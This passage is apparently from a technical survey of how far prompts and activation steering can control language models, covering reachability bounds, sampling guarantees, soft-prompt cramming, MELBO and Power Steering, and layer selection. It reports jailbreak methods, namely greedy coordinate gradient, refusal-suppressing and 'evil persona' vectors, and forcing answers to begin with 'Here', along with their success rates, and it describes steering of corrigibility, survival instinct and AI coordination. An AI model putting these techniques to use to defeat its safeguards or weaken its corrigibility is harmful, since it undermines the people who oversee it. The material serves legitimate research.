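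Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer. Like a prefix, a prompt that receives a share a of the attention turns the output t at a position in x₀ into (1 − a)t + aw, where w is a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. Now split t into a part along the desired output y\* and a part t⊥ at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel what is left of t⊥, which is possible only if a‖w‖ is at least (1 − a)‖t⊥‖. Since both a and ‖w‖ have upper limits, k prompt tokens cannot reach y\* if

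‖t⊥‖ > k · (e^α / g) · σM

Here M is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector, and σ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. The term g is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the tokens in x₀, and e^α is the highest exponentiated score that a prompt token could get. If e^α/g is 0.2 and σM is 1, ten prompt tokens can cancel a t⊥ of length at most 2. The bound rules out reaching a target that leaves a t⊥ of length 3 with fewer than 15 prompt tokens.

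The bound can prove that an output is unreachable, but not that it is reachable. It is also loose, because e^α assumes that queries and keys line up perfectly. Bhargava and colleagues leave stacks of layers with nonlinear parts as an open problem.

For whole models, they searched for prompts instead. Their program first built prompts of one, two and three tokens, each time trying every token in the vocabulary in front of the current prompt and keeping the best. If none worked, it ran greedy coordinate gradient, a method from jailbreak research, with 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. This started from random tokens, and in each of 34 rounds it used gradients to list promising replacements and tested 768 single-token replacements. The starting texts came from Wikipedia, and the target was always one token.

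| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true next token | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.42% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the least surprising, since the true next token is often one to which the model already assigns a high probability. It is more surprising that prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the tokens Falcon-7b had ranked among the least likely its top choice. Among the tokens the search reached, the original rank hardly predicted the length of the prompt.

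The program's failure on 54% of the targets in the last row is only weak evidence that no prompt exists for them, because it tried at most about 300,000 of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible prompts for each target. Bhargava and colleagues therefore treat the percentages of targets reached as lower bounds. In the first two experiments, the unreached share fell roughly exponentially as prompts got longer, so a limit of 20 tokens would probably have raised these percentages.

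### Estimating reachable sets by sampling

A search starts from a chosen output. Apple's GenCtrl toolkit instead draws inputs at random and records which outputs occur. Cheng and colleagues divide the range of outputs into N bins, for example ten bands of a formality score between 0 and 1. The user then picks two small numbers. A bin counts as negligible if its probability is below p, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing any bin that is not negligible. The number of samples m must satisfy

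m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

If a bin has probability at least p, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With up to N such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the logarithmic term. For ten bins with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, log(0.005)/log(0.95) is 103.3, so 104 samples are enough.

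This argument doesn't depend on how the model works. Cheng and colleagues checked the result on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They used 10,000 of its answers to approximate the true distribution and repeated the estimate 200 times. About 40 samples were enough to reach the guaranteed reliability, so the formula overestimated the number needed by a factor of about 2.5.

Rare outputs are much more expensive to rule out. With ten bins and p = 0.001, the formula gives 5,296 samples. (An illustration in the paper, with eight bins and the same p, gives 2,204. The formula actually yields 5,073, and the smaller figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.)

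To estimate what is controllable, the toolkit samples k starting prompts, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps the bins that all of them share. A second theorem requires

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where α is the share of starting prompts on which failure is acceptable, ε limits the error in the final set, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that error. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ_C = 0.025, this means 64 starting prompts. All 64 reachable sets have to be right at once, so an overall confidence of 95% takes 198 samples per prompt instead of 104, or about 12,700 dialogues in total.

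Any bin that appears in the sample is reachable, because the input that reached it is recorded. A missing bin may still be reachable by some input outside the sample, and the guarantee is only that its probability under the chosen input distribution is probably below p. The gibberish prompts from the Falcon experiments are an example, since a sample of ordinary requests would almost never include one. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* expresses a similar reservation about the theorem of Soatto and colleagues, because the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible.

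### How often models proved controllable

Cheng and colleagues tested three small open models on four text tasks. Each dialogue began with an unrelated opening line, followed by a request such as "Generate a story that is 25% formal". If the answer missed the target, an automatic reply told the model whether it was too high or too low, for up to five turns. The table gives the share of the outcome range that the models could reach from at least nine in ten openings when the request included worked examples.

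| Task | Share of the range that was controllable |
| --- | --- |
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B 100%, SmolLM3-3B less |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Gemma3-4B 80%, the other two less |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | Gemma3-4B 61%, SmolLM3-3B 18%, Qwen3-4B 7% |
| An even or an odd number | Qwen3-4B 100%, the other two less |

Without the examples, none of the three models was fully controllable for formality. Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B had full coverage on two tasks but almost none on word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Larger versions of Qwen, up to 14 billion parameters, covered more of the range, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

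A model can also reach an outcome without reliably producing it on request. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the whole range of color saturation, but the saturation of their images had almost no correlation with the level specified in the prompt. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, usually produced an even or odd number as asked, but it still failed the controllability test because its success depended on the opening line.

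These percentages depend on both the model and how the prompt phrases the request. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees do not transfer to other distributions of inputs. Qwen3-4B would probably reach many of the word lengths it missed if a prompt gave it a sentence with long words and told it to repeat that sentence. The 7% therefore applies only to requests for a numerical word length and is not a limit on what prompts can do. One could also run the toolkit with steering vectors as inputs at each layer and compare the results, but the published experiments used only prompts.

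### Activations that no prompt produces

There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so they produce finitely many activations at each layer, with empty space between them. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely lands in that empty space, so no prompt produces exactly the same activation.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, had already proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at their last tokens. For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a function of the model's weights. If every part of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it exactly around every point, then so is this function. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere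 or zero only on a set of volume zero. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. Random initial weights then fall outside this set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues also show that any finite number of gradient descent steps keeps them outside it.

Mishra and colleagues apply this argument to the distance between a steered activation on one prompt and an ordinary activation on another, for both random and difference-of-means vectors. They also prove that if a vector is chosen to make the two activations equal at one position, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

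For random vectors, the result can be proved without any theory of transformers. Only finitely many vectors would move a given activation exactly onto one that a prompt produces, and a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them. This holds even for a random vector a billionth as long as the activation, which would hardly ever change a word of the output. An activation can therefore be outside the set that prompts produce without being unusual in any way that matters.

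The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, and its initial weights come from a continuous distribution. A collision is easy to build by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector.
- For difference-of-means vectors, each of the two sets contains at least two prompts, the prompts differ in length, and no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Prompts for chat models usually violate the last condition as written, because they all begin with the same formatting tokens, though nothing suggests that this makes exact matches likely.
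- Arithmetic is exact. Real models round their numbers, some of them heavily. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions between prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered the models with one vector that suppresses refusal and one that induces an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They mainly used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations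 but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When they instead took the token whose activation was nearest at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

SipIt only searches prompts of the same length as the original. To test longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the query. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model began to comply, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Neither test can rule out every prompt, so the evidence that no exact match exists comes from the theorem.

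### Different activations, same text

A caption in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, by Mishra and colleagues, states that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The paper's theorem does not support this, because it is about activation vectors, and many different vectors lead to the same text. A token is the top choice whenever the final vector falls in the region where that token's logit is highest. Such a region normally contains infinitely many vectors, and a prompt needs to produce only one of them. The same is true of a whole answer, because a small enough change to the activations leaves every top-scoring token in place. The paper's abstract has two versions, and the one in the ICLR 2026 conference listing is more careful. It refers to whether a prompt can realize steered "activation states", while the other refers to steered "behavior".

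In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, Mishra and colleagues showed the one-billion-parameter Llama model a text it had written under steering and told it to copy the text. The model reproduced it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

A prompt that already contains the answer can easily match behavior, because the model only has to copy it. Steering is more impressive because the same vector works on many questions, so the fair comparison is with a single piece of text that also does. Mishra and colleagues tried one such text, forcing the model to begin its answer with the word "Here". They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

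| Model | No attack | Answer starts with "Here" | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

On the first two models, starting the answer with one word works nearly as well as the steering vector. The scoring is crude, as the 47.7% for Gemma with no attack suggests, and not every chat interface lets users write the start of the answer. Still, text seems able to make these models follow the rule "comply with any request". In the last row, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, blocked the one-word attack completely but barely reduced the success of steering. A model can therefore resist one text attack and remain open to steering, though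 other text might still work.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that success in steering a model toward harmful answers does not prove that users could get those answers by prompting. This would be true even without the theorem, because the two attacks require different access. Showing that prompts cannot produce a behavior would require a bound on outputs, such as the counting argument for eleven-token answers. A near match between activations would also be informative, since it could be enough to produce the same text, but they leave near matches to future work.

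*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a case where changing an activation has exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. Suppose that in one attention head an existing token has an exponentiated score of 3 and the value v, and an added prompt token has an exponentiated score of 1 and the value v′. A single token with an exponentiated score of 4 and the value 0.75v + 0.25v′ would contribute the same to the head's output as the two together. A steering vector at the existing token can therefore replace the prompt token if it moves the value a quarter of the way toward v′ and raises the exponentiated score from 3 to 4. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists whenever some direction changes the score without changing the value.

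For one query, this head's output is exactly the same with the steered token as with the prompt token, even though the steered token's activation may be unlike anything a prompt produces. The match is also exact for queries that differ from that one only in directions that leave the relevant scores in proportion. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from this set of exact matches. Longer prompts generally shrink the set. Zhu and Zhu hold all other activations fixed and don't extend the result to a whole model.

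They did find that brief steering can have effects similar to those of prompting. Across four models and five tasks, they added the vector only for a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes for just that token. This often kept much of the control that comes from steering at every generated token, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. The balance between control and damage was competitive with that of prompting. On some tasks, the brief intervention even affected the format of a final answer that the model gave after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning.

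## Searching for an internal vector that produces a chosen output

An experimenter can choose a layer and a target output, then use gradient descent to search for a vector at that layer that makes the frozen model produce the target. This method can compare layers, which prompt experiments cannot do because they change only the input text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) ran the first direct test of this kind on a transformer in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. An earlier test, described in *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), used LSTMs, older networks that pass a running state from word to word. A single vector, added to the state at every step, had to make a frozen two-layer model write one exact sentence.

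### One vector per sentence

Subramani and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. They drew 256 sentences of up to 128 tokens from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and searched for a separate vector for each sentence. They started from a random vector z, added it at a chosen place in the network, and adjusted it for up to 500 optimization steps to raise the probability of each token in the sentence given the tokens before it. To test z, they gave the model only z and a start token, and had it continue with its top-scoring tokens.

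The table gives the average BLEU-4 score, which compares runs of up to four words in the model's text and the target. A score of 100 means exact recovery. The layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Where z enters | Added at every position | Added at the first position only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 33.99 | not reported |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.25 | not reported |
| Layer 0, after the multilayer perceptron | 97.68 | not reported |
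| Layer 6, after attention | 100 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the multilayer perceptron | 100 | 99.25 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.04 | not reported |
| Layer 11, after the multilayer perceptron | 6.29 | not reported |
| Just before the unembedding | 6.72 | not reported |

The search succeeds at almost every layer and fails only at the two ends of the model. At each end, moving the intervention point across a single multilayer perceptron changes the score from poor to good.

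The argument about constant vectors after the last layer explains why z fails when added just before the unembedding. To write "the dog saw the cat", the model must rank "dog" above "cat" after the first "the" and "cat" above "dog" after the second, but z can only raise the logit of "dog" by the same amount both times. Adding z one perceptron earlier raises the score to 86.04. No attention remains after that point, so the improvement must come from the perceptron, which is nonlinear and can turn the same z into different changes at different positions.

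The score of 6.72 therefore reflects a limit of using one shared vector, not a limit of the layer. With a new vector at each generation step, the last layer could produce any sentence whose tokens can each have the highest logit under the unembedding.

The scores for the first position are more remarkable, because z changes only the start token's activation there. Later positions have to produce the rest of the sentence by attending to that position in the few remaining layers. A vector of 768 sixteen-bit numbers has enough room for a 128-word sentence, since it takes up 1,536 bytes and the sentence only about 900, but nobody had trained GPT-2 to decode sentences from such vectors.

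Part of the information needed to recover a sentence comes from the model itself. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for the same sentences with their words shuffled, and worst for random tokens. When Subramani and colleagues limited z to 384 dimensions, the score fell to 83.29, and with 192 it fell to 43.43.

### Constant vectors near the output of newer models

Researchers can also search this way for one vector that improves a model's answers to many prompts. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, along with versions that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, science, coding or following instructions. They froze each original model's weights and trained vectors to make it imitate the improved version. With one constant vector at each controlled layer, the original model recovered over 85%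 of the improvement on most tasks.

When applied to one layer at a time, a constant vector worked well at low and middle layers but poorly near the output, and longer training did not noticeably help. Gradients at shallow and late layers were of similar size, so weak gradients did not cause the poor results. LoRA remained effective when applied to a single late layer, as did training all of that layer's weights.

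Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the late vector vary with the activation it was added to:

h′ = h + σ(a · h) b

Here b is the direction to add, a is a second trained vector, and σ turns a · h into a number between 0 and 1. Scaling b by σ(a · h) improved performance at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant in place of σ(a · h) did not reproduce the improvement. The late vector had lacked a way to respond to the input, as we would also expect from the x-and-m example.

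A constant vector added at the last layer can still affect a long answer if it changes the right token. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained for reasoning, reports that the last-layer vector mainly affected the first generated token, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. That token then enters the model as input at layer 0, so all the layers can respond to it.

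### 1,568 tokens from one input vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized a one-vector soft prompt until a frozen model reproduced a given text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for book passages of 1,568 tokens, and even for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. This seems to conflict with the score of 33.99 at GPT-2's embedding, which suggests that layer 0 is a poor place to intervene.

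The experiments differ in several ways:

| Experiment | Model and vector width | Placement at layer 0 | Maximum training steps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subramani and colleagues | GPT-2, 768 | Added to every embedding | 500 | BLEU 33.99 |
| Subramani and colleagues | GPT-2, 768 | At a position of its own | 500 | BLEU 81.7 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 768 | At a position of its own | 5,000 | 80 tokens |
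| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 | At a position of its own | 5,000 | 1,568 tokens |

Giving the vector its own position seems to account for much of the conflict. In GPT-2, this raised the score from 33.99 to 81.7 with the same model and layer, though the second figure covers only the sentences from books. Ten such vectors scored 98.7. A vector at its own position leaves the embeddings of the real words unchanged and supplies a key and a value at every layer, which later positions can use to different degrees, whereas a vector added to every embedding shifts all the words by the same amount before the model processes them. GPT-2's first perceptron seems to be the sensitive point, because the score is 33.25 when the vector is added just before it and 97.68 when it is added just after. The experiments do not explain why.

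If z were added only to the start token's embedding, that position would hold a freely chosen vector, which is almost the same as a soft prompt of length one. The score would then probably be much closer to 81.7 than to 33.99. The low score comes from adding the same z to every embedding, so it doesn't show that intervening at layer 0 can't produce the target sentences.

The length of text that one vector can reproduce depends partly on model size. Pythia-160M, whose vectors are as wide as GPT-2's, reproduced 80 tokens, about a twentieth of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. Pretraining and design must matter too, since Pythia-2.8B reproduced only 128 tokens and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut pretrained models down to their first few layers and briefly fine-tuned them to compensate. The amount of text that one vector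 could reproduce rose steadily with the number of layers they kept, and also rose with the width of the model. This fits the idea that the layers above the vector decode it.

The role of training is harder to judge because neither experiment varied only the number of steps. Only an eighth of the GPT-2 test sentences had more than 40 words, so most were well within the 80 tokens that Pythia-160M could manage. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall from 81.7 to 100, so a longer search might have helped.

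Scoring also differed. GPT-2 had to write each sentence unaided, while Kuratov and colleagues used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after seeing the true tokens before it, and required 99% accuracy. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the 1,568-token experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and measured 99.96% accuracy with teacher forcing but 40.44% when the model wrote unaided. The few errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, and a wrong start makes the text after it wrong too.

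The paper's own method lengthens the target by one token at a time, and only after the model reproduces the current text exactly. By this stricter standard, it reached 1,438 tokens on average, close to the original figure.

### Looking for large effects without a target

Other searches start without a target text. MELBO, a method from 2024 whose name stands for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", needs only a prompt. It adds a vector v to the stream at an early source layer and adjusts v to change the activations at a later target layer as much as possible:

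maximize Σᵢ ‖h′(ℓ, i) − h(ℓ, i)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

Here ℓ is the target layer, i runs over the token positions, and h and h′ are the activations without and with v. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and the experimenter reads the steered text to find out what each one does. Vectors whose length R is too small change nothing of interest, while those that are too long make the model produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length as the learned ones usually change only the wording of the model's normal answer.

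One test used Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, and an arithmetic prompt that encouraged it to answer immediately. Seven of 32 MELBO vectors made the model work through the problem step by step. One of them raised the model's accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%, although the search had optimized only for large changes in later activations.

For a small R, the change at the target layer is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian from the source layer to the target layer. The best v is the direction that J stretches most, its top right-singular vector. Each later singular vector is the most stretched direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) uses these directions as steering vectors in a method called Power Steering.

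The name comes from power iteration, which finds the vectors without writing out the whole matrix J. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by JᵀJ and rescales it. Suppose J stretches one direction by a factor of 5 and leaves another unchanged. Each round then multiplies the ratio of the two components by 25, so a vector that started with equal parts of both has a ratio of 625 to 1 after two rounds. For a real model, finding the top few vectors for one pair of layers takes about 15 forward passes.

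This takes little enough compute that every pair of source and target layers can be mapped, even though a 28-layer model has 378 pairs. For each pair, the map shows how far the vectors shift next-token probabilities. In maps of Qwen3-8B, source layers from the early middle to the late middle gave large shifts most consistently, and those in the final third gave smaller ones. Very early source layers could also give large shifts, but sometimes because the text became incoherent.

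The length allowed for the vectors strongly affected these maps. The first maps used vectors of length 10 at every layer, although the perceptrons' outputs had lengths of about 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. As a result, early vectors wrecked the text and late ones looked artificially weak. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream made the effects more coherent across layers, but a large shift in probabilities sometimes still reflected only a small change in formatting.

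Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering and MELBO with contrastive steering, a difference-of-means method. They tested Qwen3-14B on seven of Anthropic's question sets about risky tendencies in advanced AI. Power Steering and MELBO steered the answers more strongly than contrastive steering did, and their vectors transferred better from one question set to another. Power Steering came close to MELBO when measured by the logits of the first answer token, but MELBO did modestly better when a language model judged sampled answers.

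In preliminary tests on the same model, the vectors from MELBO and Power Steering acted at layer 7 and the contrastive vector at layer 22. Because the layer and the method changed together, the results don't establish that early layers work better. The experimenter also picked the best of 12 candidates for each of the two newer methods. At high strengths, the vectors from those methods often left the model without a clear answer, which the contrastive vector never did.

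### Reusing a vector, and failing to find one

A successful search proves that the target is in the reachable set for that starting text, but the vector may be useless for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues took vectors that reproduced a text and placed them before multiple-choice questions. Accuracy dropped moderately, even with the original text still in the prompt. On tasks where the model had to write its answer, it lost almost all of its ability. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored that ability. They describe such vectors as "brittle steering" rather than a summary the model can use.

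Some vectors can be reused within limits. Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then subtracted the average negative vector from the average positive one. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made GPT-2 write "the desserts were very tasty". This still requires a search to find a vector for the original sentence. They also tried drawing 24 random vectors with the same means and variances as thousands of successful ones, but only five produced full sentences.

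A Power Steering vector for a small Qwen3 base model was more general. It raised accuracy from 6% to 90% on arithmetic problems like the one used to find it, and helped with several other kinds of calculation. But it lowered accuracy on harder word problems from 79% to 68%.

Finding a vector that produces a behavior also doesn't show that its direction is the only one that does. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, with each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones at its layer. Accuracy on science questions was 67.5% with the first set and still 62.0% with the eighth. Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors for the same text could lie far apart, and that every straight line they checked between two of them passed through points where the output had errors. In GPT-2's middle layers, however, eight searches for the same sentence led to vectors that were close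 together, and their average still scored 99.4.

Failed searches are much weaker evidence than successful ones. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that MELBO is not guaranteed to find a particular behavior. In one test, the experimenter had trained a model to multiply instead of add whenever a problem included the numbers 4 and 2. MELBO never brought out this behavior, although it was present in the weights.

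Even a search with a definite target can stop far short of what is reachable. Tarasov and colleagues rewrote their input vector as e = Wz + b, where z has far fewer dimensions than e, and trained W, z and b together. This changes the optimizer's path but not the reachable set, because b alone can be any vector. Yet the average length of text they could reproduce from one vector rose from 335 to 957 tokens for SmolLM2-1.7B, and from 214 to 697 for a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. Treating 214 tokens as the limit for that Gemma model would have underestimated it by more than a factor of three.

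## Steering different behaviors from different layers

Researchers who steer models usually compute a vector as a difference of means instead of searching for one, add it at several layers, and keep the layer where it works best. If the best layer were the same for every behavior, they would need to find it only once per model. In studies that apply one method to many behaviors, the best layers within a model are mostly close together. But two studies of the same model can find quite different best layers, so the steering method seems to matter at least as much as the behavior.

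### Seven behaviors in four models

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors: refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a quick reward to a better later one) and coordination with other AI systems. Each test question has two answers, one of which shows the behavior. The score is the probability of that answer after the probabilities of both answers are rescaled to sum to one.

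Raj computed a separate vector for each behavior at every layer, then rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average length. In a coarse scan, Raj added each vector at every layer with strengths of −1 and +1 and found the layer where the two scores differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at each of the nine layers centered on that one, and chose the layer with the largest sum of maximum increase and maximum decrease in the score. For example, a layer that could raise the score by 0.15 and lower it by 0.10 would have a sum of 0.25.

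The table gives the winning layers, counting from 0. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

| Behavior | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Myopic reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
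| AI coordination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The best layer depends more on the model than on the behavior here. Layer 13 was best in 15 of the 21 cases in the 32-layer models, while Qwen2.5's best layers are about two-thirds of the way up. The order of the behaviors also changes from model to model. Survival instinct has the earliest best layer in Llama 2 and the latest in Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj chose the layers using only 68 to 300 questions per behavior, so differences of a layer or two may be noise.

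The coarse scan treats layers unequally. A strength of 1 equals the average length of the seven vectors at that layer, which can be a larger share of the activation at one layer than at another. A layer that needs a strength of 2 could therefore score poorly in the coarse scan and be left out of the nine layers Raj examined closely.

In a separate test, Raj kept the relative size constant, adding vectors one-fifth as long as the typical activation at each of seven depths. Raj then measured how much each behavior's vector changed the scores for the other six behaviors. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. So even at a constant relative size, side effects were largest near the middle. But the average covers all four models, and Qwen2.5's best layers are much later.

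### What a behavior change costs

A vector that changes a behavior can also damage unrelated abilities. After choosing the layer, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behavior most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit on each of three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the largest loss in the 95% confidence interval, rather than to the measured loss. For example, if the measured loss is 1 point but the interval extends to a loss of 2.5, the strength fails a 1-point limit and passes a 3-point one.

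Raj uses "behavior–capability frontier" to mean the largest behavior change available at each budget for benchmark losses. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions give 56 cases. Raj fixed the chosen steering strengths, then checked on new questions that the behavior still changed and benchmark losses stayed within the budget.

| Loss allowed on each benchmark | Cases with a usable nonzero strength | Of these, cases that passed on new questions |
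| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

At the tightest budget, the behavior change held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost capability. Some of these failures may only reflect wide confidence intervals, as Raj acknowledges. The behavior changes were modest, averaging 0.124 on new questions across the distinct settings. They averaged about 0.17 in Llama 2 and 0.16 in Mistral, but only 0.09 in Llama 3.1 and 0.08 in Qwen2.5. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the vectors' direction mattered, not just their length.

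A setting can pass these three benchmarks and still do harm elsewhere. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Success on two-answer questions did not always carry over to free writing. The sycophancy vectors still worked in both directions there, but hallucination rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector.

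Raj did not use capability to choose the layer. A layer with a slightly weaker effect and much less damage to capability could have given a better frontier, but the procedure would never have selected it. The layers in the first table are therefore the best for changing the behavior, but may not be the best for steering a model that still has to do other work.

### Twenty behaviors with a shared band

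Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Your LLM, Your Style*) tested 20 behavioral styles drawn from psychological questionnaires, such as organization, obedience, sincerity and financial risk-taking. Each scenario offers two sensible options. In one scenario, thirty spice jars sit jumbled in a cabinet, and the model can leave them or sort them alphabetically. To make the steering vectors, the researchers wrote a rationale for each option, averaged the activations over each rationale, and subtracted one average from the other.

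They measured control at a layer by how much the share of runs choosing one option changed between a negative and a positive steering strength. If the model chose to leave the jars in 10% of runs at one end and 95% at the other, the range would be 0.85. They counted a pair of strengths only if fewer than 1% of the answers were unreadable, both on average and at the worst strength in between. Without this filter, some early layers would have seemed highly controllable only because the text became unreadable at one end.

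In Llama-3.1-8B, the range for five representative behaviors averaged 0.82 to 0.89 at layers 8 to 12 and fell below 0.30 after layer 14. All 20 behaviors shared this band of effective layers. Other models also had a band, but at different depths. Control peaked at 0.26–0.28 of the model's depth in two Llama models and at 0.44–0.49 in two Gemma models. In Qwen2.5, the peak moved deeper with model size, from 0.41 at 7 billion parameters to 0.45 at 14 billion and 0.51 at 32 billion.

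The steering vectors also worked in other settings. Liu and colleagues made them from scenarios in which the model says what it would do itself, then used them at the same layer and strengths when the model gave advice or carried out a task. Across all seven models and four settings, the target option's share was 21% without steering, 83% with the positive strength and 10% with the negative one.

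The 20 behaviors may not independently confirm the band, however. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, a behavior's own vector moved the choices by 78 percentage points on average, and a random vector of the same length moved them by 9. Vectors for other behaviors, at nearly right angles to the behavior's own, still moved them by 43. Part of what the layers share could therefore be a general sensitivity to vectors that push the model off its usual choice. Liu and colleagues point out that the model's stated reasons still differed. A sensation-seeking vector produced an answer about leaving recipes scattered for the thrill of the hunt, while the organization vector produced one about disliking the structure of a single binder.

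### Different best layers for the same model

The two studies have two models in common and favor different layers in each. In Llama 3.1 8B, Raj selected layers 12 to 16, while Liu and colleagues found the best control at layers 8 to 12 and little control after layer 14. The gap is larger in Qwen2.5 7B, where one study selected layers 17 to 19 and the other found a peak at layer 11.

The two studies steered different behaviors, but they also intervened differently. Liu and colleagues added the vector both while the model processed the scenario and while it generated text, so later layers could draw on altered activations at every word of the scenario. Raj added it only from the start of the answer. Raj also took the vectors from the answer position, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over whole rationales. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which of them explains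 the difference in the best layer.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a study of steering with single vectors, reports that the effective layers depend heavily on the concept. It cautions that testing at only one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another layer.

### Fifty behaviors at layer 15

This warning applies to *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B but steered only at layer 15. The behaviors ranged from punctuation habits to imitations of Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model whom to play.

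| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
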